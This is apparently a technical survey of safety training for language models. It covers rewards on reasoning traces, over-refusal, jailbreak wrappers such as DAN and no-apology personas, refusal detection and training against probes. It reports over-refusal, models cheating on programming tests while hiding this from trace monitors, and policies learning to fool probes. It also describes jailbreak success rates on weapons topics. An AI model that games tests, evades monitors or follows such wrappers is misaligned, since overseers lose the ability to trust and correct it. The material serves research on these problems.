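| Recognises it at once, then gives a harmful answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The last two rows get the same reward, although only one has a harmful answer. A trainer who cared more about the answer could give it more weight. The recognition score depends on the length of the trace. A trace that recognises the harm in its third sentence scores 0.5 if it has four sentences and 0.9 if it has twenty, so a policy can raise its score by adding filler after that sentence. It could also open every such trace with a stock sentence about harm.

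On benign prompts, SARA bases the reward on the answer and not the trace. A judge rates how fully the answer refuses on a scale from 0 to 10, and the reward is one minus a tenth of that rating.

The researchers trained two DeepSeek models on 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones likely to cause over-refusal. Half the prompts came with flawed reasoning, as in RECAP. They also trained RECAP on the same prompts. The first three columns of results come from StrongREJECT with prefills, and the last two show the percentage of benign prompts the model did not refuse.

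| Model and training | Traces recognising harm | Safe answers | DSAR | OR-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen3-8B, original | 53.4 | 87.9 | 33.2 | 67.6 | 66.5 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B, RECAP | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B, SARA | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 | 91.2 | 88.0 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B, original | 32.9 | 53.7 | 25.6 | 97.8 | 92.7 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B, RECAP | 70.9 | 99.0 | 19.5 | 99.6 | 93.0 |
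| DS-Qwen2-14B, SARA | 77.0 | 95.9 | 15.3 | 96.8 | 93.8 |

SARA made the traces safer and more consistent with the answers, but its answers were slightly less safe than RECAP's. Even on 500 harmful prompts with no attack, the smaller SARA model gave 23 unsafe answers and the RECAP model gave 6, though the share of traces that recognised harm was almost the same (72.8% and 71.0%). Against H-CoT, an attack that hijacks a model's safety reasoning, both SARA models gave unsafe answers nearly half the time.

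The same judge scored recognition during training and in the later evaluation, so the policy might have learned that judge's quirks. Two other judges measured similar gains over RECAP for the smaller model under attack, at 15.3 and 18.2 points, compared with the original judge's 17.3.

The ablations on DS-Qwen3-8B show how much each part of the reward matters under attack:

| Reward on harmful prompts | Traces recognising harm | Safe answers | DSAR |
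|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 | 99.4 | 29.1 |
| Safety of the trace only | 64.2 | 99.4 | 15.6 |
| Early recognition only | 71.6 | 93.3 | 18.5 |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1 | 97.4 | 14.7 |

Rewarding only the trace's overall safety made answers as safe as rewarding the answers themselves did, and it achieved nearly all of the reduction in DSAR. The remaining difference of 0.9 points is about three prompts out of 313. The early-recognition term mainly increased the number of sentences that recognise harm, which it directly rewards, and seems to have caused the less safe answers. The ablations do not cover over-refusal, so they do not show what caused the large improvement on OR-Bench.

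Training on flawed starts also had a drawback. It lowered the share of the smaller model's traces that recognised harm on ordinary prompts from 89.0% to 72.8%, though it raised the share under attack from 62.9% to 75.1%.

### SEAR: rewarding harmful exploration

In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) gave four open reasoning models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that most traces never explored the harmful reading of the request. When a trace did become harmful, the answer tended to become harmful too. They think such models refuse by reflex and use the reasoning as a "rubber stamp". In mathematics, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the error and backtrack. They want a model to do the same with a harmful idea, so that it can tell which requests really are dangerous.

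SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning) therefore rewards harmful content in the trace and safety in the answer. If $m(\cdot)$ is the highest harm score from a moderation classifier, the rewards on a harmful prompt are

$$r_h(z) = \min\big(m(z),\, 0.3\big), \qquad r_s(y) = 1 - m(y).$$

Because of the 0.3 cap, making the reasoning even more harmful does not increase the policy's reward. On harmless prompts, which make up half the training data, the reward depends only on how helpful the answer is and whether it is a refusal.

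At first, Kim and Kumar added the two rewards and used the sum for the whole rollout. The answers soon became safe, and the remaining differences between rollouts then came mostly from how harmful the reasoning was. GRPO's normalisation can turn even small differences into full-sized updates. The reasoning kept getting more harmful despite the cap, and this spread to harmless prompts, where the answers became less helpful.

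They then left out rollouts whose answers already had the highest safety score. This produced the opposite problem. Harmful reasoning and harmful answers usually occur together, so making the remaining answers safer also made the reasoning less harmful, and the exploration disappeared.

The solution was to calculate separate advantages for the trace and the answer. The table uses a group of four replies with invented scores. The middle row stands for two identical replies.

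| Reply | $r_h$ | $r_s$ | Advantage from the sum | Trace advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reasoning, safe answer | 0.3 | 1.0 | +1.22 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| Harmless reasoning, safe answer (two replies) | 0 | 1.0 | +0.17 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Harmful reasoning, harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.2 | −1.57 | +1.00 | −1.73 |

With the sum, the last reply's reasoning gets a large penalty because its answer was harmful. With separate advantages, the update encourages its reasoning and discourages only its answer. The policy can then learn to explore harm in its reasoning and still give a safe answer. But separate advantages also mean that, on harmful prompts, the reasoning gets no credit for leading to a safe answer. To stop the exploration from growing without limit, Kim and Kumar update only on rollouts whose answer advantage is not zero, so the pressure towards harmful reasoning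 stops once all the answers to a prompt are equally safe.

Training with competing rewards can swing back and forth, and the resulting models vary between runs. The researchers therefore trained four models and averaged their weights to make the final one, SEAR-1.5B. They did the same for the two versions they compared it with.

Safety, $d$, is the share of PAIR and GCG attacks that failed. Compliance, $c$, is the share of benign but alarming prompts that the model answered, averaged over XSTest and two similar tests. The combined score is $\sqrt{(d^2+c^2)/2}$. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.892 for training that rewarded only the answer and 0.910 for the summed rewards. TARS with 7 billion parameters scored 0.909.

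This kind of average favours lopsided results. A model with 1.0 for safety and 0.8 for compliance would score 0.906, slightly more than one with 0.9 for both, and a model that refused everything would score 0.707. Averaging the weights leaves only one model for each method, so the four runs do not show how much the score would vary if someone repeated the training.

The researchers also started the models' traces with harmful reasoning from another model. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, SEAR's answers had an average safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 after answer-only training and 0.610 for the original Qwen3-1.7B. Training with summed rewards gave a score of 0.894, so separate advantages added little here.

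### Which kind of reasoning to reward

SEAR deliberately trains the pattern that SARA treats as a failure, but the two methods differ less on DSAR than this suggests. Kim and Kumar print a SEAR trace that contains a plan to blackmail someone with explicit images, then a statement that this is illegal and the model should refuse, then more drafting of threats, and finally a refusal. DSAR would probably count this trace as safe, because the metric requires only one sentence that recognises the harm and refuses. SARA's reward would be lower because the recognition of harm comes late and the trace contains harmful content.

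Zhou and colleagues argue that a model cannot reliably refuse if it does not recognise harm in its own reasoning. A prefill can then lead it to a harmful answer. Safe traces also matter for a practical reason: if users can read the trace, a blackmail plan in it can do harm whatever the final answer says. Kim and Kumar care mainly about the final answer. They argue that a model trained to avoid harmful thoughts will refuse ambiguous requests without working out whether they are dangerous, and will have no practice at recovering when someone forces it to think harmfully.

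Neither set of results settles the question. SARA was tested on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and SEAR on one with 1.5 billion, with different attacks and scores. Both teams report better results on benign prompts than with answer-only training, at least on some models, even though they rewarded opposite kinds of reasoning. Either explanation for the improvement could be wrong. SEAR's harmful exploration takes place on harmful prompts, and the claim that it helps the model judge benign ones is an inference.

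A fair test would train copies of one model on the same prompts, with separate advantages for the trace and the answer in every version. Only the trace's reward would differ: no reward, SARA's reward for early recognition, or SEAR's reward for exploring harm. A fourth version could reward a trace for considering both a harmful and an innocent reading of the request. Training each version several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

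The researchers could then edit the finished traces and sample new answers, much as Yamaguchi and colleagues did with fixed traces. If exploration helps SEAR judge ambiguous requests, removing the harmful passages from its traces should make it refuse more benign requests. If recognising harm early makes SARA safer, removing the sentences that recognise harm should make its answers less safe. If neither edit changes the answers, the reasoning does not affect them. The experiment would not show how much harmful content is acceptable in a visible trace, which depends on who can read it.

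### Whether the trace remains good evidence

Developers also read reasoning traces, or chains of thought, to find out what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that this can be far more effective than watching only actions and outputs. In a later use of deliberative alignment, OpenAI trained o3 to reason about rules against scheming, and covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of test cases. But OpenAI noted that these results depend on being able to read and trust the model's reasoning.

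Rewarding the trace could weaken that evidence. OpenAI reported in 2025 that strong supervision of the trace can teach a model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. A policy trained with SARA might write that a request is harmful because that sentence earns a reward, so a monitor could miss a real problem. SEAR makes harmful plans a normal part of the reasoning before a refusal, so a monitor that looks for such plans would raise many false alarms. TARS and RECAP do not score the content of the trace, but training on the answer can still influence it.

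Some companies have rewarded traces by accident. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the traces, but it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and still expects strong enough pressure on the traces to do damage. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the analysis, mostly agreed and pointed out that Anthropic had made the same mistake with models including Opus 4.6. These cases suggest that a little accidental grading may do no obvious harm, but SARA and SEAR apply the pressure deliberately, on every harmful prompt.

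Later training may be able to repair some of the damage. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, took a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to cheat on programming tests while hiding it from a monitor that read its trace. The monitor caught only 1.4% of the cheating. They then rewarded each trace $z_i$ for making its own output $y_i$ more predictable than the other traces for the same prompt did:

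$$r_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\Big[\log \pi(y_i \mid x, z_i) - \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\pi(y_i \mid x, z_k)\Big)\Big].$$

This reward needs neither a monitor nor labels for bad behaviour, so the policy has no particular monitor to evade. Training also limited how far the model's outputs could change for a given trace, which makes it harder for the model to invent a private code. After training, the monitor caught 37.4% of the cheating, and false alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces instead brought detection to 3.9%, so length was not the main reason for the improvement.

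More than three fifths of the cheating still escaped, and Anwar and colleagues tested this fix on code, not refusals. It may work less well on refusals. If a model answers every harmful prompt with the same stock apology, that apology is about equally probable after any of its traces, so the reward is close to zero whether or not the trace is honest.

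## Telling harmful requests from benign ones that look alike

Over-refusal usually starts in the training data. If alarming words, role-play or encoded text occur mostly in harmful prompts, a policy can get most of its reward by refusing any prompt that contains them. For example, if 300 of 1,000 harmful training prompts use role-play but only 10 of 1,000 benign ones do, a prompt with role-play is harmful 97% of the time. Refusing all role-play is then right for 300 prompts and wrong for 10. GRPO may never correct those 10 refusals, because it learns nothing from a prompt the policy always refuses.

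Trainers can create this imbalance themselves. A common defense against jailbreaks is to rewrite harmful requests as role-play or translation tasks and train the model to refuse them. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusing Intent, Not Form* that if benign requests aren't rewritten in the same way, the model can learn to refuse because of the form itself. A penalty for refusing benign prompts, like AlphaAlign's, helps only if some of those prompts contain the misleading cues.

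### Over-refusal in the hidden states

The right response to an alarming text depends on what the user wants done with it. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B by putting texts into task frames, which are instructions such as "Translate into French". They used five frames: translation, sentiment analysis, rephrasing, decoding ciphers and answering questions from supplied documents. They counted any refusal of a legitimate task as over-refusal, however alarming the text. For example, refusing to translate a question about making chlorine gas at home is over-refusal, because the result would be a question in French, not instructions. They did not count rephrasing as a benign task, because making a harmful text more persuasive can itself do harm.

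The direction for each kind of refusal is the average hidden state of the refused prompts minus that of answered benign prompts. The direction for correct refusals was similar across tasks, but the direction for over-refusals varied. The cosine similarity between the two was only 0.41 at layer 17. In the middle layers, prompts grouped mainly by task, and the over-refused prompts lay among the answered prompts for the same task.

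Deleting the harmful-refusal direction is a poor way to reduce over-refusal. It cut over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it also cut correct refusals from 65% to 20%. A task-dependent intervention eliminated over-refusal but still cut correct refusals to 30%, less than half the original rate.

All 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from translation and sentiment analysis, which are too few tasks to support a general claim. In a larger set of 3,725 prompts in twelve frames, the model similarly refused a text in one frame and accepted it in another. If this pattern holds widely, benign training prompts need to cover many tasks, because correcting over-refusal in translation may do little to correct it in sentiment analysis.

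### The same wrappers around both kinds of request

In August 2026, Wu and colleagues introduced Wrapper-Based Intent-Form Augmentation (WIFA). A wrapper is text around a request that changes its presentation but not what it asks for. WIFA applies seven families of wrapper to both harmful and benign requests: academic research, fiction, safety consulting, a hypothetical case, the role of DAN ("Do Anything Now", a supposedly unrestricted AI), other personas without ethics, and formatting rules that forbid apologies. For example, it presents both a request for a fake news article that would cause panic and a question about reducing air pollution as dialogue for a thriller.

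Wu and colleagues start with 250 harmful requests and 500 benign ones from Alpaca. They put each request in seven wrappers, which produces 1,750 harmful examples and 3,500 benign ones. A third of the requests in every wrapper family are harmful, so the family doesn't indicate the right action. They also add two unwrapped versions of each harmful request, for a total of 5,750 examples. All versions of one request form an intent group.

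The model receives $w(d)$, a plain request $d$ inside a wrapper $w$. The example reply first restates $d$ and then gives $y_0$, the model's response to $d$ alone before this training. $y_0$ is a refusal if $d$ is harmful and a helpful answer if $d$ is benign. This trains the model to identify the request before responding to it, and nobody has to label each wrapped version separately.

WIFA removes one shortcut but leaves others. The only unwrapped requests in the set are harmful, so a missing wrapper always means "refuse". Alpaca's ordinary questions rarely contain alarming words, so those words still signal harm. Within a family, the wrapper's wording can also differ between harmful and benign requests. In Wu and colleagues' example, the harmful request is addressed to a persona called OMEGA and the benign one to an "evil trusted confidant". If such differences were systematic, a model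 could still use the exact wording to decide whether to refuse.

When Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these examples, its refusal rate on disguised harmful requests rose from 22.1% to 63.6%. But its refusal rate also rose, from 25.7% to 69.7%, on OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are benign. Those prompts have alarming words and no wrapper, so both remaining shortcuts lead the model to refuse them.

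### WIFA-Boost

Wu and colleagues developed two ways to improve on this result. One of them, WIFA-Boost, adds a second stage of imitation with the same harmful examples and the 500 benign requests without wrappers. Refusals on OR-Bench fell to 56.0%, and refusals of disguised harmful requests stayed at 63.7%.

In the second stage, plain requests are no longer all harmful, but every wrapped request is. WIFA was meant to break this correlation between wrapping and harm. The correlation may help explain why WIFA-Boost resists disguised attacks so well, but it could also make the model refuse innocent role-play. The over-refusal tests, OR-Bench and XSTest, would probably miss this because neither was designed around such wrappers.

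Wu and colleagues conclude that the order of the training stages matters, because reversing them left refusals of disguised requests at only 22.2%. This result looks suspicious because the reversed run ends with training on the full WIFA data, which alone had raised the figure to 63.6%. The reversed run also scores almost the same as the untrained model on every safety test, and both score exactly 92.0% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. A fault in the run, such as evaluating the wrong weights, would explain these scores at least as well as the order of training.

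### Anchored group-consistent refusal training

The other method, anchored group-consistent refusal training (A-GCRT), adds two terms to the imitation loss. One penalises the model for treating versions of a request differently, and the other pushes it towards the correct decision for the whole group of versions.

At each update, the trainer picks one intent group and three wrapped versions $x_1, x_2, x_3$ from it. The method scores each version at the point where the model has restated the request and is about to respond:

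$$s(x) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \ell(r) - \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \ell(c).$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens that often start a refusal and $\mathcal{C}$ contains tokens that often start an answer. A positive score means the model is leaning towards refusal. With $\bar s$ as the mean of the three scores, the added terms are

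$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3}\big(s(x_i) - \bar s\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}} = \begin{cases}\max(0,\ m - \bar s) & \text{if the request is harmful,}\\ \max(0,\ m + \bar s) & \text{if it is benign,}\end{cases}$$

and the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{var}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}\big).$$

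The main experiments used $\lambda = 0.3$, $\gamma = 1$ and a margin of $m = 5$. At a score of 5, the most likely refusal token is about 150 times as probable as the most likely answering token.

Suppose three versions of a harmful request score 6, 4 and −1, so the model would probably answer the last one. The mean is 3, the variance is 8.67 and the anchor loss is 2, and together the two terms add 3.2 to the total loss. The variance term raises the low score but also lowers the two high ones. If all three versions scored −4, the variance would be zero and the anchor loss 9, and the two terms would add only 2.7. They can therefore penalise a single failure more than consistent compliance, and only the imitation loss and the anchor keep the model from learning to give the same wrong answer to every version.

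The score is also crude. Wu and colleagues build $\mathcal{R}$ from only the first token of openings such as "I cannot", "I'm sorry" and "Sorry". Most of these reduce to "I", so an answer that starts "I recommend" counts as leaning towards refusal. $\mathcal{C}$ includes "The" and "No", which can also begin a refusal.

Requiring the same decision in every wrapper assumes that the wrapper never changes the right decision. This is reasonable for DAN, but not for every wrapper. Translating a question about chlorine gas is harmless, but having a character in a novel explain the method is not. A user's claim to be a safety consultant may be true, and for a dual-use request it is some evidence about intent. WIFA's harmful examples are meant to be harmful in any wrapper, so they give the model no practice with requests where the wrapper changes the right decision.

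### Intent groups and GRPO groups

GRPO samples several replies to one prompt and trains the policy on differences in their rewards. A-GCRT instead uses intent groups, which contain several prompts that ask for the same thing, and treats differences in how the model handles them as errors. It needs no rollouts or reward because it calculates the loss directly from the model's logits. When the model answers every version of a harmful request, the anchor still supplies a correction, whereas GRPO would get no learning signal from eight harmful answers.

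A trainer could combine the two ideas by pooling rollouts from several wrappers in one GRPO group. If the policy always refuses the plain version of a request and always answers the fictional version, separate groups give no training signal. A pooled group would contain both refusals and harmful answers, so the harmful answers would get negative advantages. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### How well WIFA works

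The table compares WIFA with other defences on Qwen2.5-7B. The safety column shows the average refusal rate on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests, disguised in five ways: a Caesar cipher, appeals to logic, misrepresentation, slang and technical terms. The next two columns show refusal rates on benign prompts, and MMLU is a general knowledge test. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Disguised harmful requests refused | OR-Bench refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU |
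|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1 | 25.7 | 10.7 | 70.1 |
| Self-Reminder | 22.7 | 29.4 | 12.4 | 66.6 |
| Intention Analysis | 43.2 | 64.1 | 14.2 | 68.2 |
| Goal Priority | 36.0 | 67.2 | 29.3 | 59.1 |
| Imitation of refusals | 36.0 | 78.9 | 14.4 | 67.5 |
| LookAhead Tuning | 42.7 | 50.6 | 14.0 | 60.8 |
| RATIONAL | 59.0 | 87.9 | 24.0 | 63.2 |
| WIFA, one stage | 63.6 | 69.7 | 20.0 | 67.9 |
| WIFA-Boost | 63.7 | 56.0 | 20.9 | 68.4 |
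| A-GCRT | 46.7 | 17.4 | 16.3 | 69.0 |

Self-Reminder, Intention Analysis and Goal Priority change only the prompt. LookAhead Tuning trains on partial previews of answers, and RATIONAL trains the model to reason about safety before answering.

A-GCRT was the only method that made Qwen safer and also reduced its refusals on OR-Bench, but Qwen's refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 10.7% to 16.3%. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and with a second source of harmful requests for all three models. A-GCRT did not reduce over-refusal on both benchmarks in any of the six combinations of model and source. WIFA-Boost also did less well on Llama, where RATIONAL beat it on all four measures in the table.

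Much of the safety gain depends on the judge. The untrained Qwen model's refusal rate on ciphered requests was 10.2% with the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, but 97.7% with GPT-4o. The replies may have been garbled text that only Qwen2.5-72B counted as compliance. Ciphered requests account for about 17 of the 24.6 points that A-GCRT gained with the main judge, and the total gain with GPT-4o was 11.2 points. The reduction on OR-Bench varied less between judges, from 25.7% to 17.4% with one and from 23.2% to 16.6% with the other.

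Averaged over the three models, the success rate of 15 attacks absent from training also fell, from 47.2% to 9.7% with WIFA-Boost and 12.4% with A-GCRT, though some of these attacks, such as BetterDAN, closely resemble the training wrappers. Against GCG, which searches for a new attack on each model, the rate fell from 47.1% to 8.9% with WIFA-Boost and 21.8% with A-GCRT. The success rate of one attack that uses ciphers rose against Llama, from 1.5% to 9.0% with WIFA-Boost and 7.0% with A-GCRT, perhaps because a model that has learned to restate hidden requests is better at decoding them.

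The ablations support combining WIFA's parts. On Qwen, imitating only the harmful examples gave a safety score of 38.7%. Adding wrapped benign requests without restating them raised the score to 43.6%, and restating requests without wrapping the benign ones raised it to 47.5%. Doing both raised it to 63.6%. For A-GCRT, over-refusal on OR-Bench was 74.5% with only the variance term and 48.7% with only the anchor.

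The size of the improvement in over-refusal is less certain. With the other settings fixed, margins $m$ of 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 gave refusal rates on OR-Bench of 29.3%, 17.4%, 49.4% and 61.3%. Only a margin of 5, the value used in the main experiments, brought over-refusal below the untrained model's 25.7%. Wu and colleagues state that they chose this value before running the comparison, but they used a single random seed. Repeating the training with different seeds would show whether 17.4% is typical.

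### Borderline examples in training

WIFA could be extended with benign requests that share subjects and alarming words with the harmful ones. Such prompts cut over-refusal by more than half in the DeShortcut-Align experiments. Several datasets supply similar material. Maskey and colleagues describe FalseReject (2025) as providing fine-tuning queries that models tend to refuse wrongly, generated from graphs of related entities. POROver (2025) uses preference training on synthetic examples. According to Wu and colleagues, WildJailbreak applies jailbreak tactics found in real use to both harmful and benign prompts, but does not group the versions of each request.

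Matched examples are especially important when a model should refuse only part of a topic. A developer may want it to explain how nerve agents affect the body and how doctors treat exposure, but not how to make them. If the training set pairs synthesis questions with questions about cooking, a model that refuses every question about nerve agents still gets the full reward. The training set needs enough benign examples from the same subject to show where the boundary lies. *Safety for Whom?* aims at this kind of controlled refusal by training a model on its own replies.

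Examples near the boundary are also the hardest to label. The AIMS annotators agreed only moderately on difficult prompts, and a wrong label on a matched pair trains the model to make the opposite of the intended distinction.

### Benchmarks for over-refusal

XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, has 200 unsafe prompts alongside its safe ones. A Stanford collection of results from 81 models lists it as saturated, which means the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. Results based partly on XSTest, such as SEAR's compliance score, are therefore more useful for comparing small research models than for comparing the latest ones.

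OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 synthetic prompts. Wu and colleagues used its hard subset of 1,319. Because the prompts are benign but resemble harmful ones, a model's refusal rate on OR-Bench is far higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. FalseReject's queries also target wrongful refusals, so refusal rates on it shouldn't be read as rates on ordinary traffic either.

A benchmark can also grade the content of a reply, not only whether it is a refusal. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande et al., 2025) includes 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. Each has its own rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions, so a judge can check for particular details instead of forming a general impression. Scale AI, which produced the benchmark, says the full set has more than 1,010 prompts and uses it to study whether safeguards still let useful information through.

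### Detecting a refusal

Most of these scores rely on a program or model to decide what counts as a refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, labelled 50 replies to harmful requests by hand and used the labels to test two automatic methods. Matching stock phrases agreed with the hand labels 68% of the time, and a version of Llama Guard agreed 86% of the time.

The phrase matcher classified every compliant reply correctly but identified only 36% of the refusals. These figures imply 25 replies of each kind, so the matcher identified 9 of the 25 refusals and would have given a refusal rate of 18% instead of 50%. In training, a reward based on it would have given no credit for the other 16 refusals. The guard identified 21 refusals and misclassified three compliant replies as refusals, which gives a rate of 48%. Fifty replies allow only a rough estimate, but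 the difference is large.

A guard model can replace a refusal detector only on harmful prompts. On a benign prompt, a refusal and a helpful answer are both safe, so the guard cannot detect over-refusal. OR-Bench instead uses an LLM judge to sort replies into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which suggest something else without answering. Maskey and colleagues used the same three classes and counted both kinds of refusal. Their judge, GPT-4o, agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.2% of the replies that both judged. Sonnet 5 did not judge all 270 replies because its own safeguards blocked some.

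An indirect refusal is usually an error when the request is plainly benign, but when the request is dual-use, it may be the partial help that safe-completion training rewards. A benchmark that counts such a response as a refusal would penalise a model for behaving as its developer intended.

### Deployed models

In December 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that covers both kinds of error. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index's five parts: adapted versions of FORTRESS, OR-Bench, CyberSecEval and Iris Safety, and a new test of whether refusals hold up against common attacks. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

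The type of average matters because a model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100 under a weighted arithmetic mean with two thirds of the weight on refusals, but zero under a weighted harmonic mean.

The Index pairs harmful and harmless requests from the same area of harm, so a model cannot score well by refusing whole topics. But it covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out areas such as bias and data privacy, where the right response depends on judgment or context, so a high score is weak evidence that a model handles dual-use requests well.

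Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This reflects what a determined user could do, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out, but a gap in results between the two groups may come from classifiers instead of refusal training.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers only attacks, measuring the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, that chance was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and 1.4% on chemical weapons for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made twenty would succeed at least once 69% of the time at a rate of 5.7%, and 25% of the time at 1.4%. Real attempts are not independent, but an attacker can keep trying,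 while someone with a legitimate question may give up after one refusal.

### When harmful requests are rare

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of harmful and benign prompts, but real traffic does not. Suppose that 0.1% of a million requests are harmful, and that a model refuses 95% of the harmful ones and 1% of the benign ones. It correctly refuses 950 requests and wrongly refuses 9,990. If $\pi$ is the share of harmful requests, and $r$ and $f$ are the refusal rates on harmful and benign ones, the share of refusals that are correct is

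$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{950}{950 + 9{,}990} \approx 8.7\%.$$

On a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, 99% of the same model's refusals would be correct. In real traffic, it would have to refuse fewer than one in a thousand benign requests for half of its refusals to be correct.

A model's refusals can be acceptable even when only a small share of them are correct, if harmful replies do enough damage. At the rates Anthropic measured for Fable 5.1, adding the claude.ai system prompt would prevent about 49 harmful replies among the million requests above and cause about 3,400 wrong refusals. That is worthwhile if one harmful reply does more damage than about 70 wrong refusals.

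The same reasoning sets the threshold for an intent classifier. Let $H$ be the harm from answering a harmful request and $B$ the benefit from answering a benign one. If the classifier learned from equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts and gives a well-calibrated probability $p$ for that mixture, the model should refuse in real traffic when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{B}{H}.$$

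With $\pi = 0.001$, the thresholds are:

| Harm of answering, relative to the benefit ($H/B$) | Refuse if $p$ is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.990 |
| 100 | 0.909 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 |
| 10,000 | 0.091 |

One threshold for every topic would therefore be too strict for minor harms or too lax for catastrophic ones. The share of harmful requests also varies by topic. It is much higher among requests that mention nerve agents than among requests in general, so their threshold is lower.

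Reward weights depend on the same quantities. If half of the training prompts are harmful, the penalties for a harmful answer and a wrong refusal should be in the ratio

$$\frac{w_{\text{harmful}}}{w_{\text{benign}}} = \frac{\pi H}{(1-\pi)B}.$$

With $\pi = 0.001$, equal penalties are right only if a harmful answer is about 1,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal. If it is only ten times as bad, the penalty for a wrong refusal should be about 100 times the penalty for a harmful answer. This assumes that the benign training prompts are typical of benign traffic. Borderline prompts are much rarer in traffic than in training, so wrongly refusing them should carry a smaller penalty.

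GRPO's normalisation would cancel such a weight in the rewards, so a trainer has to apply it to the advantages or change how often each kind of prompt appears.

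## What happens when a model is trained against its own probe

If the reward depends on a probe's score, a model can get a higher reward without behaving better. It may keep giving harmful answers and change only its hidden states or wording, so that the probe stops detecting the harm. Whether this happens depends on how the score affects the weight updates, how accurate the probe is, and whether the trainer keeps refitting it.

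### How a probe's score changes the weights

The policy's weights affect a probe's score in two ways. They determine which reply the policy writes, and they determine the hidden states it computes for that reply. Let $R_\theta(x,y)$ be the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, where the subscript marks its dependence on the weights. Since $\nabla\pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R_\theta(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R_\theta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) + \nabla_\theta R_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

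The $\nabla\log\pi$ term makes high-scoring replies more probable. The $\nabla R$ term changes the model's hidden states so that the same reply gets a higher score.

GRPO treats each reward as a fixed number attached to a sampled reply, so it omits $\nabla R$. Probe-guided fine-tuning holds the sampled text fixed and backpropagates through the probe into the layers that produced the hidden states, so it uses the $\nabla R$ term and omits the $\nabla\log\pi$ term. It can still change what the model writes, because later layers compute the next-token probabilities from the altered hidden states.

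Suppose the reward is $-z$, where $z = w \cdot h + b$ is a linear probe's score, and four replies score 3, 2, 2 and 1. Moving every hidden state a fixed distance against $w$ could lower all four scores by 5, regardless of the replies' content. Backpropagating the reward through the probe would push the hidden states in this direction, because $z$ falls fastest along it. The shift would change the scores to −2, −3, −3 and −4, but GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the advantages would stay the same and GRPO would not reward the shift.

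Hidden states can drift away from a fixed probe under GRPO, because an update that changes the policy's replies also changes the weights that compute its hidden states. The reward then favors replies that the probe gets wrong. The policy's later hidden states also depend on the text it has already written, so if some harmful replies happen to use wording that the probe scores low, GRPO makes that wording more likely.

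Running the probe on a frozen copy of the original model prevents the drift and makes $\nabla R$ exactly zero, but the policy can still learn wording that the probe misses. A frozen probe used in GRPO, like the one in TSC-GRPO, has this weakness no matter which model its hidden states come from.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, tests what happens when the gradient passes through the probe. The researchers used probes as the only safety signal, without example refusals or a judge.

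They started with two models that readily comply with harmful requests. One was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which never had refusal training. The other was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that deletes a model's refusal direction. They fitted the probes to 750 harmful and 750 benign replies from BeaverTails, a public dataset, and gave every token the label of its whole reply. With $y = 1$ for harmful and $-1$ for benign, a single probe minimises the hinge loss

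$$\max(0,\ 1 - y z),$$

which is zero once a token's score lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least 1.

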